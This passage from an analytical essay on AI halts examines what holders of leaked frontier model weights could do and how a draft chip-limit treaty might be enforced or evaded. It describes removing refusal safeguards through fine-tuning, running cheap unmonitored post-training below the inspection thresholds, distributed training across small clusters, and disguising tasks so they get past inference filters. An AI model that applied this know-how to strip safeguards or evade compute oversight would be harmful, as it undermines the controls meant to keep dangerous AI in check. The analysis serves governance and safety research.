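The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over AI research. The forecasters put a policy into the model and see how far it moves the dates of milestones, such as an AI that fully automates AI research and, later, one that could do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland reports the median because the inputs are uncertain and the results vary widely.

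For Anthropic's delay, the forecasters assumed that pretraining starts six weeks late while all other research continues. This assumption explains most of the result, because staff can still run experiments, improve training methods and refine existing models during those weeks, and the postponed run then begins with whatever they have learned. The company therefore loses less than six weeks of progress, though it does lose some weeks of use of a better model. The exact number is uncertain because it comes from a model of a process nobody has yet observed from start to finish, but the reason it is small does not depend on the details.

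Even the training schedule may not have meaningfully slipped by six weeks. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway, which outsiders cannot check. RogerDearnaley points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow it down in a way that postponing one run does not.

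The same model gives larger delays for measures that affect the research itself. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the model for superintelligence and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They say these delays are modest because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

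Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would go further and limit the share of computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable. In their example, a company initially uses 64% for such research. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", their term for runaway progress driven by AI research, by roughly a year.

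A year is longer than most estimates of the American lead. Followers take longer to catch up if the leaders slow down than if they stop, because the leaders keep making progress. The catch-up time is then the lag divided by the difference between the two speeds. If American companies halved their speed and a Chinese rival seven months behind continued at their former speed, the rival would catch up in 14 months, compared with seven under a full stop. If the rival stole the leaders' best model on the first day, it would catch up immediately, as it would under a full stop, and then progress twice as fast as they did.

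Amodei and the AI Futures Project both accept that the lead is short but disagree about what to do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wants the democracies to slow down somewhat, coordinate with China on safety and keep their export controls. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, and so would need China's agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement was serious. If China kept racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

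## What the holder of copied weights can and cannot do

How much a copied model helps its holder depends on the chips, data and skilled people they already have, so the damage a leak does to a halt depends on who has the copy.

Three kinds of holder cover most of the range of resources. A criminal group might have ten skilled hackers and a million dollars. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how training methods leak, assumes that a crime syndicate would spend at most a million dollars on one operation. A mid-sized technology firm employs machine-learning engineers and can rent a few hundred chips for months. A state with large data centres has tens of thousands of chips and can assign its best researchers to the work.

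### Running one copy

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The space it needs depends on how many weights, or parameters, it has and how precisely the holder stores each one:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H100, have 1,280 gigabytes in total, which leaves about 280 for the context, the text the model is working on. Thirteen chips could hold the weights but would leave almost no room for context.

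The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is larger. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on its release (问舟, 2026). Either size is far too much for a home computer.

*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes how Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran the previous model, Kimi K3, on H100s the day after Moonshot published the weights. Kimi K3 has the same number of parameters. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, which in theory would fit on twenty chips. But the software has to divide each layer evenly among the chips, and this model's layers can be divided only among 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Sixteen were too few, so Hyperstack used 32. The model was ready eleven minutes after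 the software started, and running it cost $64 an hour on spare capacity that the provider can take back.

Ordinary rental costs more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an hourly price of $2.74 per chip for actual deals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. At those prices, 32 chips cost between $770,000 and $990,000 a year. A criminal group with a million dollars could run one copy for about a year, and a mid-sized firm could afford to run several.

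Newer chips have more memory, so a holder needs fewer of them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, which makes a widely used program for running models, puts the minimum for Kimi K3 at eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen B200s. Older models also need less hardware. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* explains how to run an earlier Kimi on a single server. Developers rarely disclose the size of closed models, so a stolen one might need more or fewer chips than Kimi.

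The holder of a published model gets a lot of help running it. Moonshot AI shared K3's design with vLLM before the release, and engineers at Nvidia and AMD helped make it run well. The download page for the company's newer model, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers ready-made commands. Someone who steals only the weights of a closed model gets none of this and has to write or steal the program that runs them. That is a serious obstacle for a criminal group, but a smaller one for a firm or state with experienced engineers.

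### Removing the safeguards

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows. The knowledge is still there, and further training can undo the refusals. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that this takes little expertise or money, and that thousands of altered versions of open-weight models are already available for download. Someone who wants a published model without safeguards may therefore be able to download one instead of altering the model themselves.

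Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to stop refusing unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals fell to nearly zero while the model kept its abilities on general tests. All three holders could probably do the same to a stolen model. Anyone estimating the harm from a leak should therefore assume that the safeguards are gone, at least until developers have models whose safeguards withstand such training.

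### Training it for new skills

Removing refusals only gives the holder access to abilities the model already has. To add new ones, the holder needs good training data and enough computing power to train the model on it.

Wallace and colleagues also tried this. They assumed an attacker much like the mid-sized firm, with technical experts, strong training software and a seven-figure budget for chips, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and overall it did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold.

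The researchers had not expected a dramatic change, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive post-training. They also noted that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology data. The result is reassuring about small attackers, but OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the model at the time, and gpt-oss was much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The team did not test whether further training could make the model better at improving AI, because they thought a modest amount would add little, which may not hold for a stronger model.

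Post-training on a larger scale can achieve much more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with substantially more post-training. Moonshot trained it on hundreds of kinds of task together and had to rework its training software, the isolated environments in which the model practises, and its checks on task quality. The company did no new pretraining and released K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), whose headline says that Kimi wants everything but has a limited number of chips. K3.1 Pro scored about 55 on one Artificial Analysis index, up from about 44 for K3.

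问舟 adds that Moonshot also replaced some of the model's layers so that long texts take less compute to process, so K3.1 Pro is not just K3 with more training. More importantly, Moonshot was improving its own model, with the code and staff that had produced it. A firm with a stolen copy would probably get results closer to those of OpenAI's experiment, while a state could come closer to Moonshot's without the giant pretraining run that a halt is most likely to forbid.

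### Distilling it into smaller models

A holder can also distil the copy into a smaller model, which will usually be less capable overall but can run on cheap hardware and is easy to pass on. The holder needs chips to generate the copy's answers and more chips to train the smaller model on them.

Generating the answers can be slow. In a report on Moonshot AI's download page, a user who ran K3 on sixteen H200 chips measured about 147 tokens (words or parts of words) a second across 54 simultaneous requests. At that speed, generating a billion tokens of training material would take about eleven weeks. A criminal group with one copy could produce a narrow set of examples, such as fraudulent messages, but would struggle to transfer the model's general ability. A firm could speed this up by running several copies at once.

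Small models are already capable enough for many crimes. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one particular score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the computing power that small models would need to repeat past cases of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, deepfakes and deceptive email. Ordinary consumer hardware could handle nearly all of these cases. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than even the highest estimates require.

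These estimates show that an attacker could afford the computing, but Puri acknowledges that it is not fully proven that models below 30 billion parameters can carry out every campaign. None of the models came from a stolen frontier model, and fraud is far from the catastrophic harm that leads people to call for a halt. The trend in cost is more worrying. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that continued during a halt, abilities that now need 32 rented chips could become affordable to people who could never have paid for them before.

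### Using copies as researchers

A holder who wants to develop AI further could use the model itself to do the research. Memory limits how many copies can work at once, so the holder may not be able to run the thousands that some people imagine doing research around the clock. One set of weights in memory can handle several tasks at the same time, but each task needs its own context, and memory for context soon runs out.

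After loading K3, Hyperstack's 32 H100s had room for about 140,000 tokens of context, shared among all users. Suppose an AI agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, needs 50,000 tokens for the code and notes it is using. The cluster could then support two agents at once. The user with 16 H200s had room for about 309,000 tokens, enough for six agents. At that rate, a thousand agents would need about 2,700 H200s.

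The amount of work a holder can get from copied weights depends heavily on its equipment. The H200s produced about nine tokens a second per chip at their busiest, while the vLLM project reports more than 2,000 on some of Nvidia's newest systems when many requests share them. The tests differed, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a state with new chips and good engineers would clearly get far more work from each chip than a criminal group with whatever it could rent. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. By that estimate, a state with a thousandth of the memory could run at least 33,000.

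Even then, AI researchers need to test their ideas, and experiments use the same chips, so a firm that spent all its chips on running agents couldn't find out which of their proposals worked. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company in 2027 might use only 5–10% of its computing power to run AI researchers, compared with 35% for their experiments and 20% for generating training data.

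Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a laboratory should run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of its best people. That may make sense for a company with plenty of excellent researchers, but a rival with few could gain from a merely competent AI, because the rival would otherwise have nobody to do the work.

It is harder to say how competent the models are at this. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warned in July that agents might do well on "textbook" research problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods used at the frontier. If so, this would handicap a follower less than a leader, because a follower can make a lot of progress by rediscovering what others already know.

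A stolen model would be most useful for research if its developer were already using it for research. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an unreleased GPT-8 that makes its research five times as fast. A country that stole the model could try to get the same speedup, but it would get the full benefit only if it also had the chips for the extra experiments.

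### What the weights leave out

Copied weights do not include the training code, the data, the methods for selecting and cleaning the data, or the practice tasks for post-training. The holder also cannot tell from the weights which experiments failed, so a rival trying to make its own version may repeat many of them.

Banerjee argues in a post that weights reveal the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged and connected) but not much else about how to do AI research. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues broadly agree with the distinction but say that weights can also reveal some of the innovations used to produce them. They say that stolen weights give the thief an ability to use immediately, whereas stolen methods help the thief build one model after another.

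Banerjee makes an exception for a model that was trained on its developer's internal documents or that keeps learning while in use. A thief might be able to extract trade secrets from such a model by prompting it. A commenter under the post doubts that current models contain such secrets or that prompting would reveal them. Even so, a developer that wants its model to help with research has good reason to train it on internal code and papers, and a thief could learn more from the weights as that training increases.

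Usually, though, methods leak in other ways. The RAND study covers what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some are simple enough for a researcher to give away in a few sentences. Participants in the study's workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, on which today's language models are built, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Developers can't confine what their employees know to a few guarded servers, as they can with weights.

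The study lists 44 routes by which outsiders could get hold of such insights. RAND's earlier work on weights did not include six of these routes, among them former employees, conversations designed to draw out information, and people reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The twenty experts who took part were most concerned about human sources. They also thought amateurs could exploit several routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Companies' internal coding assistants are another risk because they may show employees information they have no permission to see.

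Keeping the methods secret could matter as much as keeping chips from a rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Researchers who left a company during a halt would take their knowledge of these methods with them. Banerjee also points out that anyone skilled enough to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too.

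### Training a successor

More organisations can now train a large model from scratch. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, developed for a South Korean government project. Its makers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 B200 chips, or about 860,000 chip-hours. At the H100's rental price of $2.74 an hour, which is probably too low for a newer chip, that would cost $2.4 million. A mid-sized firm could pay that, but it would gain little from the training if it had already stolen a better model.

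Developing a model better than the stolen one is much harder. Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. They also have to pay for research and experiments before the final training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training of its V3 model, excluding that earlier work. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

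The holder of a leading model's weights can continue training the copy, have it generate data for a new model, and use it to write code and plan experiments. A state with large data centres could combine all of these. If it also had the original developer's methods, it might need little more than the developer would to produce the next model. Without them, it would have to work out the missing steps. It is unclear how long that would take, because no state is publicly known to have done it with stolen frontier weights.

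### Which danger each holder poses

The agent counts below are based on an assumed 50,000 tokens of context per agent and on the limited performance of the H100 and H200 setups described above. Well-tuned modern systems could support many more agents.

| Use | Criminal group | Mid-sized firm with rented chips | State with large data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | One copy for about a year | Several copies | Thousands of copies |
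| Remove safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train it for new skills | Very little | In a few chosen fields | Across many fields |
| Distil it | Into narrow tools | Into useful small models | Into small or large models |
| Use it for research | Two or three agents | About a hundred agents | Ten thousand agents or more |
| Train a better successor | No | Very unlikely at the frontier | Possible, sooner with stolen methods |

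A criminal group can cause harm with a copied model almost as soon as it gets the model running, but it has no realistic way to develop a more dangerous one.

The firm is more likely to cause harm by selling or publishing what it makes. It may have a legitimate purpose, such as building a better tool for testing computer security, and still give thousands of customers a model that is good at breaking into networks. Its post-training could make the model more dangerous in one field, but it lacks the chips to continue the frontier development that the leading developers have halted.

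A state with a copy of the weights could use it for espionage or military hacking while its laboratories worked on a successor. The successor is the greater concern for a halt, and only a few holders have the data centres to build one. Those holders are easier to identify than everyone who might misuse a model, though not necessarily easier to stop.

Banerjee suggests that other states might pay a thief more than $100 million for frontier weights, though he doubts they would be worth that much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. During a halt, such a sale could give the weights to a government able to build on them, even if the thief could only run the model.

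## Whether limits on chips still bind those who hold the weights

Even if the weights cannot be recovered and a holder ignores the halt, governments might still prevent that holder from developing the model further by denying it chips. This is the best reply to the argument that a halt fails once weights have spread.

The fullest plan for limiting chips is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta of MIRI published in November 2025. It relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a type of lithography machine critical to producing them. Most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A site with 100,000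 H100s needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and the power lines that supply it are visible in satellite images.

### What the draft treaty would limit

The United States and China would lead the treaty, each with a veto, and bring in as many other states as they could. It limits training runs by FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
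| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Before starting a run in the monitored band, a developer would hand over its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the computing used in training instead. They deliberately set the ban below the level of frontier models at the time, such as DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The low limit leaves some room for training methods to improve before a legal training run becomes dangerous.

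The treaty would also limit where chips can be. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them, so inspectors would need to tell training from inference. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also restrict the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so chips on slow cables can run a model but can't practically train one. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

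*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits but no memory limit. Scher and colleagues added one to make it harder to spread a training run over many small clusters. According to the earlier draft's notes, 16 chips is twice the number described in the book as clearly safe.

### Models that already exist

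By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would not require anyone to delete them. It would treat all further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, which is subject to the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. According to the notes on this article, governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are public, but they can prevent large modifications. The same reasoning would apply to stolen weights.

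The concession about use is clearly right. The trillion-parameter model described earlier fits on 16 H100s, so its holder could run it legally on a cluster that nobody inspects. The memory limit does cover some larger models, such as Kimi K3, which needs more than 16 H100s and would require a declared site to run as published. A compressed or distilled version might still fit under the limit.

The confidence about modifications is less secure. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for training. If the cluster achieves 40% of that, a year of training comes to:

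16 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations a second × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

In about a year, a holder of leaked weights could do twice the computation the treaty allows for post-training, without owning enough chips to attract an inspection. That amount is 20 times the level at which monitoring is supposed to start, but only a fifth of the level at which the treaty bans new models. The holder could pass the post-training limit in about six months, or in 73 days if the chips ran as Scher and colleagues assume, with faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Such a run would be illegal, but the monitoring wouldn't reveal it.

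Memory requirements make retraining a leaked model harder than the amount of computation alone would suggest. Training normally takes several times as much memory as inference, because the chips also have to store working values for every weight they adjust. Sixteen H100s that can barely run a trillion-parameter model could not retrain all of it in the usual way, though their owner could still adjust a small part of the model or distil it into a smaller one. The treaty would therefore not stop small holders from using or modestly altering a leaked model, but it would make it very hard for them to match Moonshot's post-training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

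### How the limits wear out

A fixed limit on FLOP gets weaker as training methods improve. If a capability takes C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

compute needed = C ÷ gᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a study of models between 2012 and 2023, which found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² in about 4.2 years, and anyone could then train such a model without approval. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale of capability and estimated a yearly factor of about six, which would shorten the time to 2.6 years.

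MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, from 16 to 60 times per year. It tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach a given score, using models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter under the post objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. If the commenter is right, nobody should expect a sixtyfold gain every year, but followers could still make one or two rapid gains during a halt if some of today's leading models are similarly inefficient.

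*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 8,000 H100s running for a year, or 29,000 for 100 days.

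The table shows how long it would be before unmonitored people could train models at each of two scales, if research continued freely.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years for 10²⁴ FLOP to fall to 10²² | Years until 16 H100s could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with a year of training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.5 |

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Kaplan's figure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because unmonitored chips may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. In a reply, Vladimir_Nesov points out that the figure covers "most" models, so Anthropic may have used more for its largest ones. The figure does shrink the margin for error. But a secret project would still need thousands of chips in one place to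 match these models today, and intelligence services have a fair chance of noticing a site that size.

Better methods reduce the compute that someone with leaked weights needs to improve their copy. If methods become six times as efficient each year, an improvement that takes 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training today would fit within the treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP in 2.6 years.

Kaplan's article concerns a different kind of limit, on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree not to go beyond certain levels of loss until they could monitor their models better. Improved methods would not weaken such a limit, because it applies to the model and not to the computing used to train it. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models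 learn to write code and solve problems. The limit would also do little to restrain someone who stole the weights, because the weights already contain the results of pretraining.

### Research by people and by leaked models

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict research mainly to stop advances in training efficiency from eroding the limits on chips. If efficiency kept tripling each year, governments would have to monitor clusters a third of the size each year to get the same protection, and would eventually have to monitor home computers. A single discovery can also weaken the limits suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computing needed for training by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore prohibit work on more efficient training, better AI chips and training spread across separate sites, while leaving most applied research alone.

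The ban on research would be harder to enforce than the limits on large clusters. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), one of the treaty's drafters reports that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the computing power of eight H100s to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do about 200 times that much computing in a year. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster that small.

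However, many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale, so a secret group would sooner or later want to test its methods on more chips. If it used a declared site, inspectors could search its training code for techniques that were not publicly known before the halt. Scher also expects that making the research a crime would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most researchers and investors obey the law, though he calls this an informal estimate.

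A ban on research could keep the limits on chips effective for much longer. If research effort fell to 10% of its former level, and the yearly gain in efficiency shrank in proportion, from sixfold to about 20%, the computing needed for a given capability would take 26 years to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²², instead of 2.6. Progress probably does not follow effort this neatly, but the example shows why the treaty needs the ban on research as well as the limits on chips.

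A leaked model that could do AI research itself would undo much of that gain. Enforcement depends heavily on people, who can change their minds, talk to inspectors or report a secret project. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments can keep track of many of them. Scher writes that AI research now takes both experts and computing, but will take only computing once models are good enough. A project would then need capable weights and unmonitored chips, and a leak would supply the weights. If leaked models restored the effort in the example to half its former level, the 26 years would shrink to about five.

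Limits on chips would still slow a project that used leaked weights. A 16-chip cluster can run only a handful of agents, so a serious programme would need many clusters or one large hidden site. Today's models still need people to guide much of the work, so a leak would weaken the ban on research but not defeat it. If a leaked model could replace those people, governments would have to rely almost entirely on finding the chips.

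### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find the largest clusters almost immediately and to spend two years looking for the smallest. The table shows their schedule alongside the time each cluster would need to break one of the treaty's limits, using their assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

| Cluster size in H100s | Authorities should have found it by | Time to train a new model with 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to post-train a leaked one with 10²³ FLOP |
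|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 73 days |

On this schedule, authorities should reach each cluster shortly before someone starting from nothing could finish a banned run on it. The schedule is too slow to stop someone who already has a leaked model, because post-training reaches its limit in a tenth of the time. In the treaty's first few months, they could finish an illegal run on a cluster of any of these sizes before anyone found it.

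Chips are hardest to find where no honest record of them exists. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Nvidia was investigating whether the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof, but that Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. If the company that designs most of the world's AI chips cannot establish where they went, treaty inspectors will struggle too.

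Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for twelve training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP over a year. The chips are presumably scattered among many buyers, and anyone who gathered enough for one run in one place, about 8,000, would need a building, several megawatts of electricity and dozens of technicians. Smuggled chips are therefore mainly a danger if a government collects them, because it could hide the building on a military base and order the staff to keep quiet.

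Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem in enforcing a ban on research. Spies and satellites can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, which would draw about 0.7 megawatts, as an ordinary factory might. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips if they see a halt coming, and might refuse to open military data centres to rivals even if they had nothing to hide.

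The treaty lets members request short-notice inspections of suspected sites, but its executive council must approve each one unanimously. At first the council would consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. They are also the two states best able to build on stolen weights. In practice, each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on informants, to whom the treaty offers asylum.

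States that never signed the treaty would lose access to new AI chips and the machines to make them. They could still rent computing power in member countries, but only at sites that inspectors monitor, and members could withdraw that access too. Against a state that tried to build superintelligence anyway, the treaty allows sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might manage a few such states if they do not already have too many untracked chips. The threat of force would be least believable against a nuclear power.

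Even when chips are declared, some uncertainty remains about how they are used. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job their chips run, and argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to check whether a company has slowed down, but not to enforce a ban. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days.

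A group might also avoid large clusters. Five legal 16-chip clusters could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year if their owners could link them over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way. It also describes the sceptics' argument that, if the technique keeps improving, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. The start-ups' models are at most a hundredth the size of the trillion-parameter model, which the treaty's memory limit makes hard to train in small pieces. Barnett suggests lowering the limits further or having internet providers look for the traffic that such training produces, but acknowledges that a competent group might disguise it.

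### Controlling what chips run

Scher and colleagues designed the treaty on the assumption that no existing model was catastrophically dangerous to run or could do much of the work of AI research. They accept that if this assumption were false, governments would have to control inference as well as training. In August 2025 they judged that it was not obvious that existing AI could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. If he is right, the treaty will need inference controls from the start.

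Most of the plan's easier checks would then lose much of their value. For example, slow cables between chips prevent training but still let the dangerous model run, so inspectors would have to know which model a chip was running or what the model was working on.

Scher describes two ways to prevent the use of chips for forbidden AI research. Chips could be locked so that they run only approved models, but somebody would have to show that every approved model was incapable of forbidden research, and similar locks on films and software have a poor record. Alternatively, an automated filter could read the prompts and answers and flag forbidden work. AI companies already filter their own services for some kinds of misuse, so adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to a rival state that the filter covered everything would be much harder, and a user might disguise the task to get past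 it.

Both methods work only on chips that inspectors have found. A single cluster is enough to run a leaked model, so governments would have to find nearly every cluster, including the small ones that the treaty deliberately exempts. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit of 16 chips might have to come down to eight. But eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 500 gigabytes when stored at half a byte per parameter. The limit would therefore have to be lower still, even though Scher and colleagues think that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

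Partial controls would still be worth having. They could keep a dangerous model off large data centres, where a holder could run thousands of copies, and confine it to small sites running a few copies each. That would greatly slow AI-driven research. It would offer much less protection against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one copy might be enough.

### Halting chip production

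If inspectors cannot keep track of chips, governments could stop companies from making them. In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Itay Knaan Harpaz argues for halting the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres used in training, enforced through export controls on ASML's machines and agreements with chip factories. His main argument is that chip factories, unlike data centres, are hard to hide. A leading factory costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and depends on equipment from a single company. Inspectors would have a few dozen large buildings to watch and would not need to read anyone's code.

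Knaan Harpaz admits that this would cost trillions of dollars and probably cause a recession. It would also disrupt weather modelling, medical imaging and other work that uses the same chips. He thinks the economy could survive this now, but that surviving it gets harder every year as more growth and people's savings come to depend on AI.

In its early years, the proposal would do little about a leak, because the holder of a copied model can use chips that already exist. Knaan Harpaz accepts that existing stocks of chips might be enough for dangerous training runs, but he expects the most dangerous capabilities to come from much larger runs than today's, and says training at the frontier takes more than 50,000 chips. Kaplan's figure, that 8,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, weakens this argument. Companies and states already have enough chips to do that many times over.

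The moratorium also allows research to continue, so existing chips would become more useful every year. If half of them wore out over four years while efficiency tripled annually, efficiency would rise 81-fold. The remaining chips could then do about 40 times as much useful training as the full stock could at the start. A halt on production therefore needs an accompanying ban on research, as the treaty's limits do. It also needs China's agreement, because China makes some AI chips of its own. Knaan Harpaz thinks China might agree because a freeze would stop it from falling further behind in chips.

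Scher and colleagues would consider a ban on chip production if monitoring proved impossible. They also discuss destroying existing chips. A state that wanted to break the treaty would then have to rebuild the industry, which could take a decade or more and would be very hard to hide. They decided against this because they thought inspectors could track chips and check their use, which would let people safely keep using today's AI. That reasoning holds only while small, unmonitored clusters cannot run dangerous models.

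## How a fast takeoff elsewhere shortens the time a halt buys

The earlier catch-up estimates are based on a rival progressing at a steady pace. But a model good enough to do AI research would speed up work on its successor, which would speed up work on the one after that. An extreme version of this feedback is a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or less. If someone with leaked weights could start one, the leaders' head start would be a poor guide to how much time their halt had gained.

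### How the feedback works

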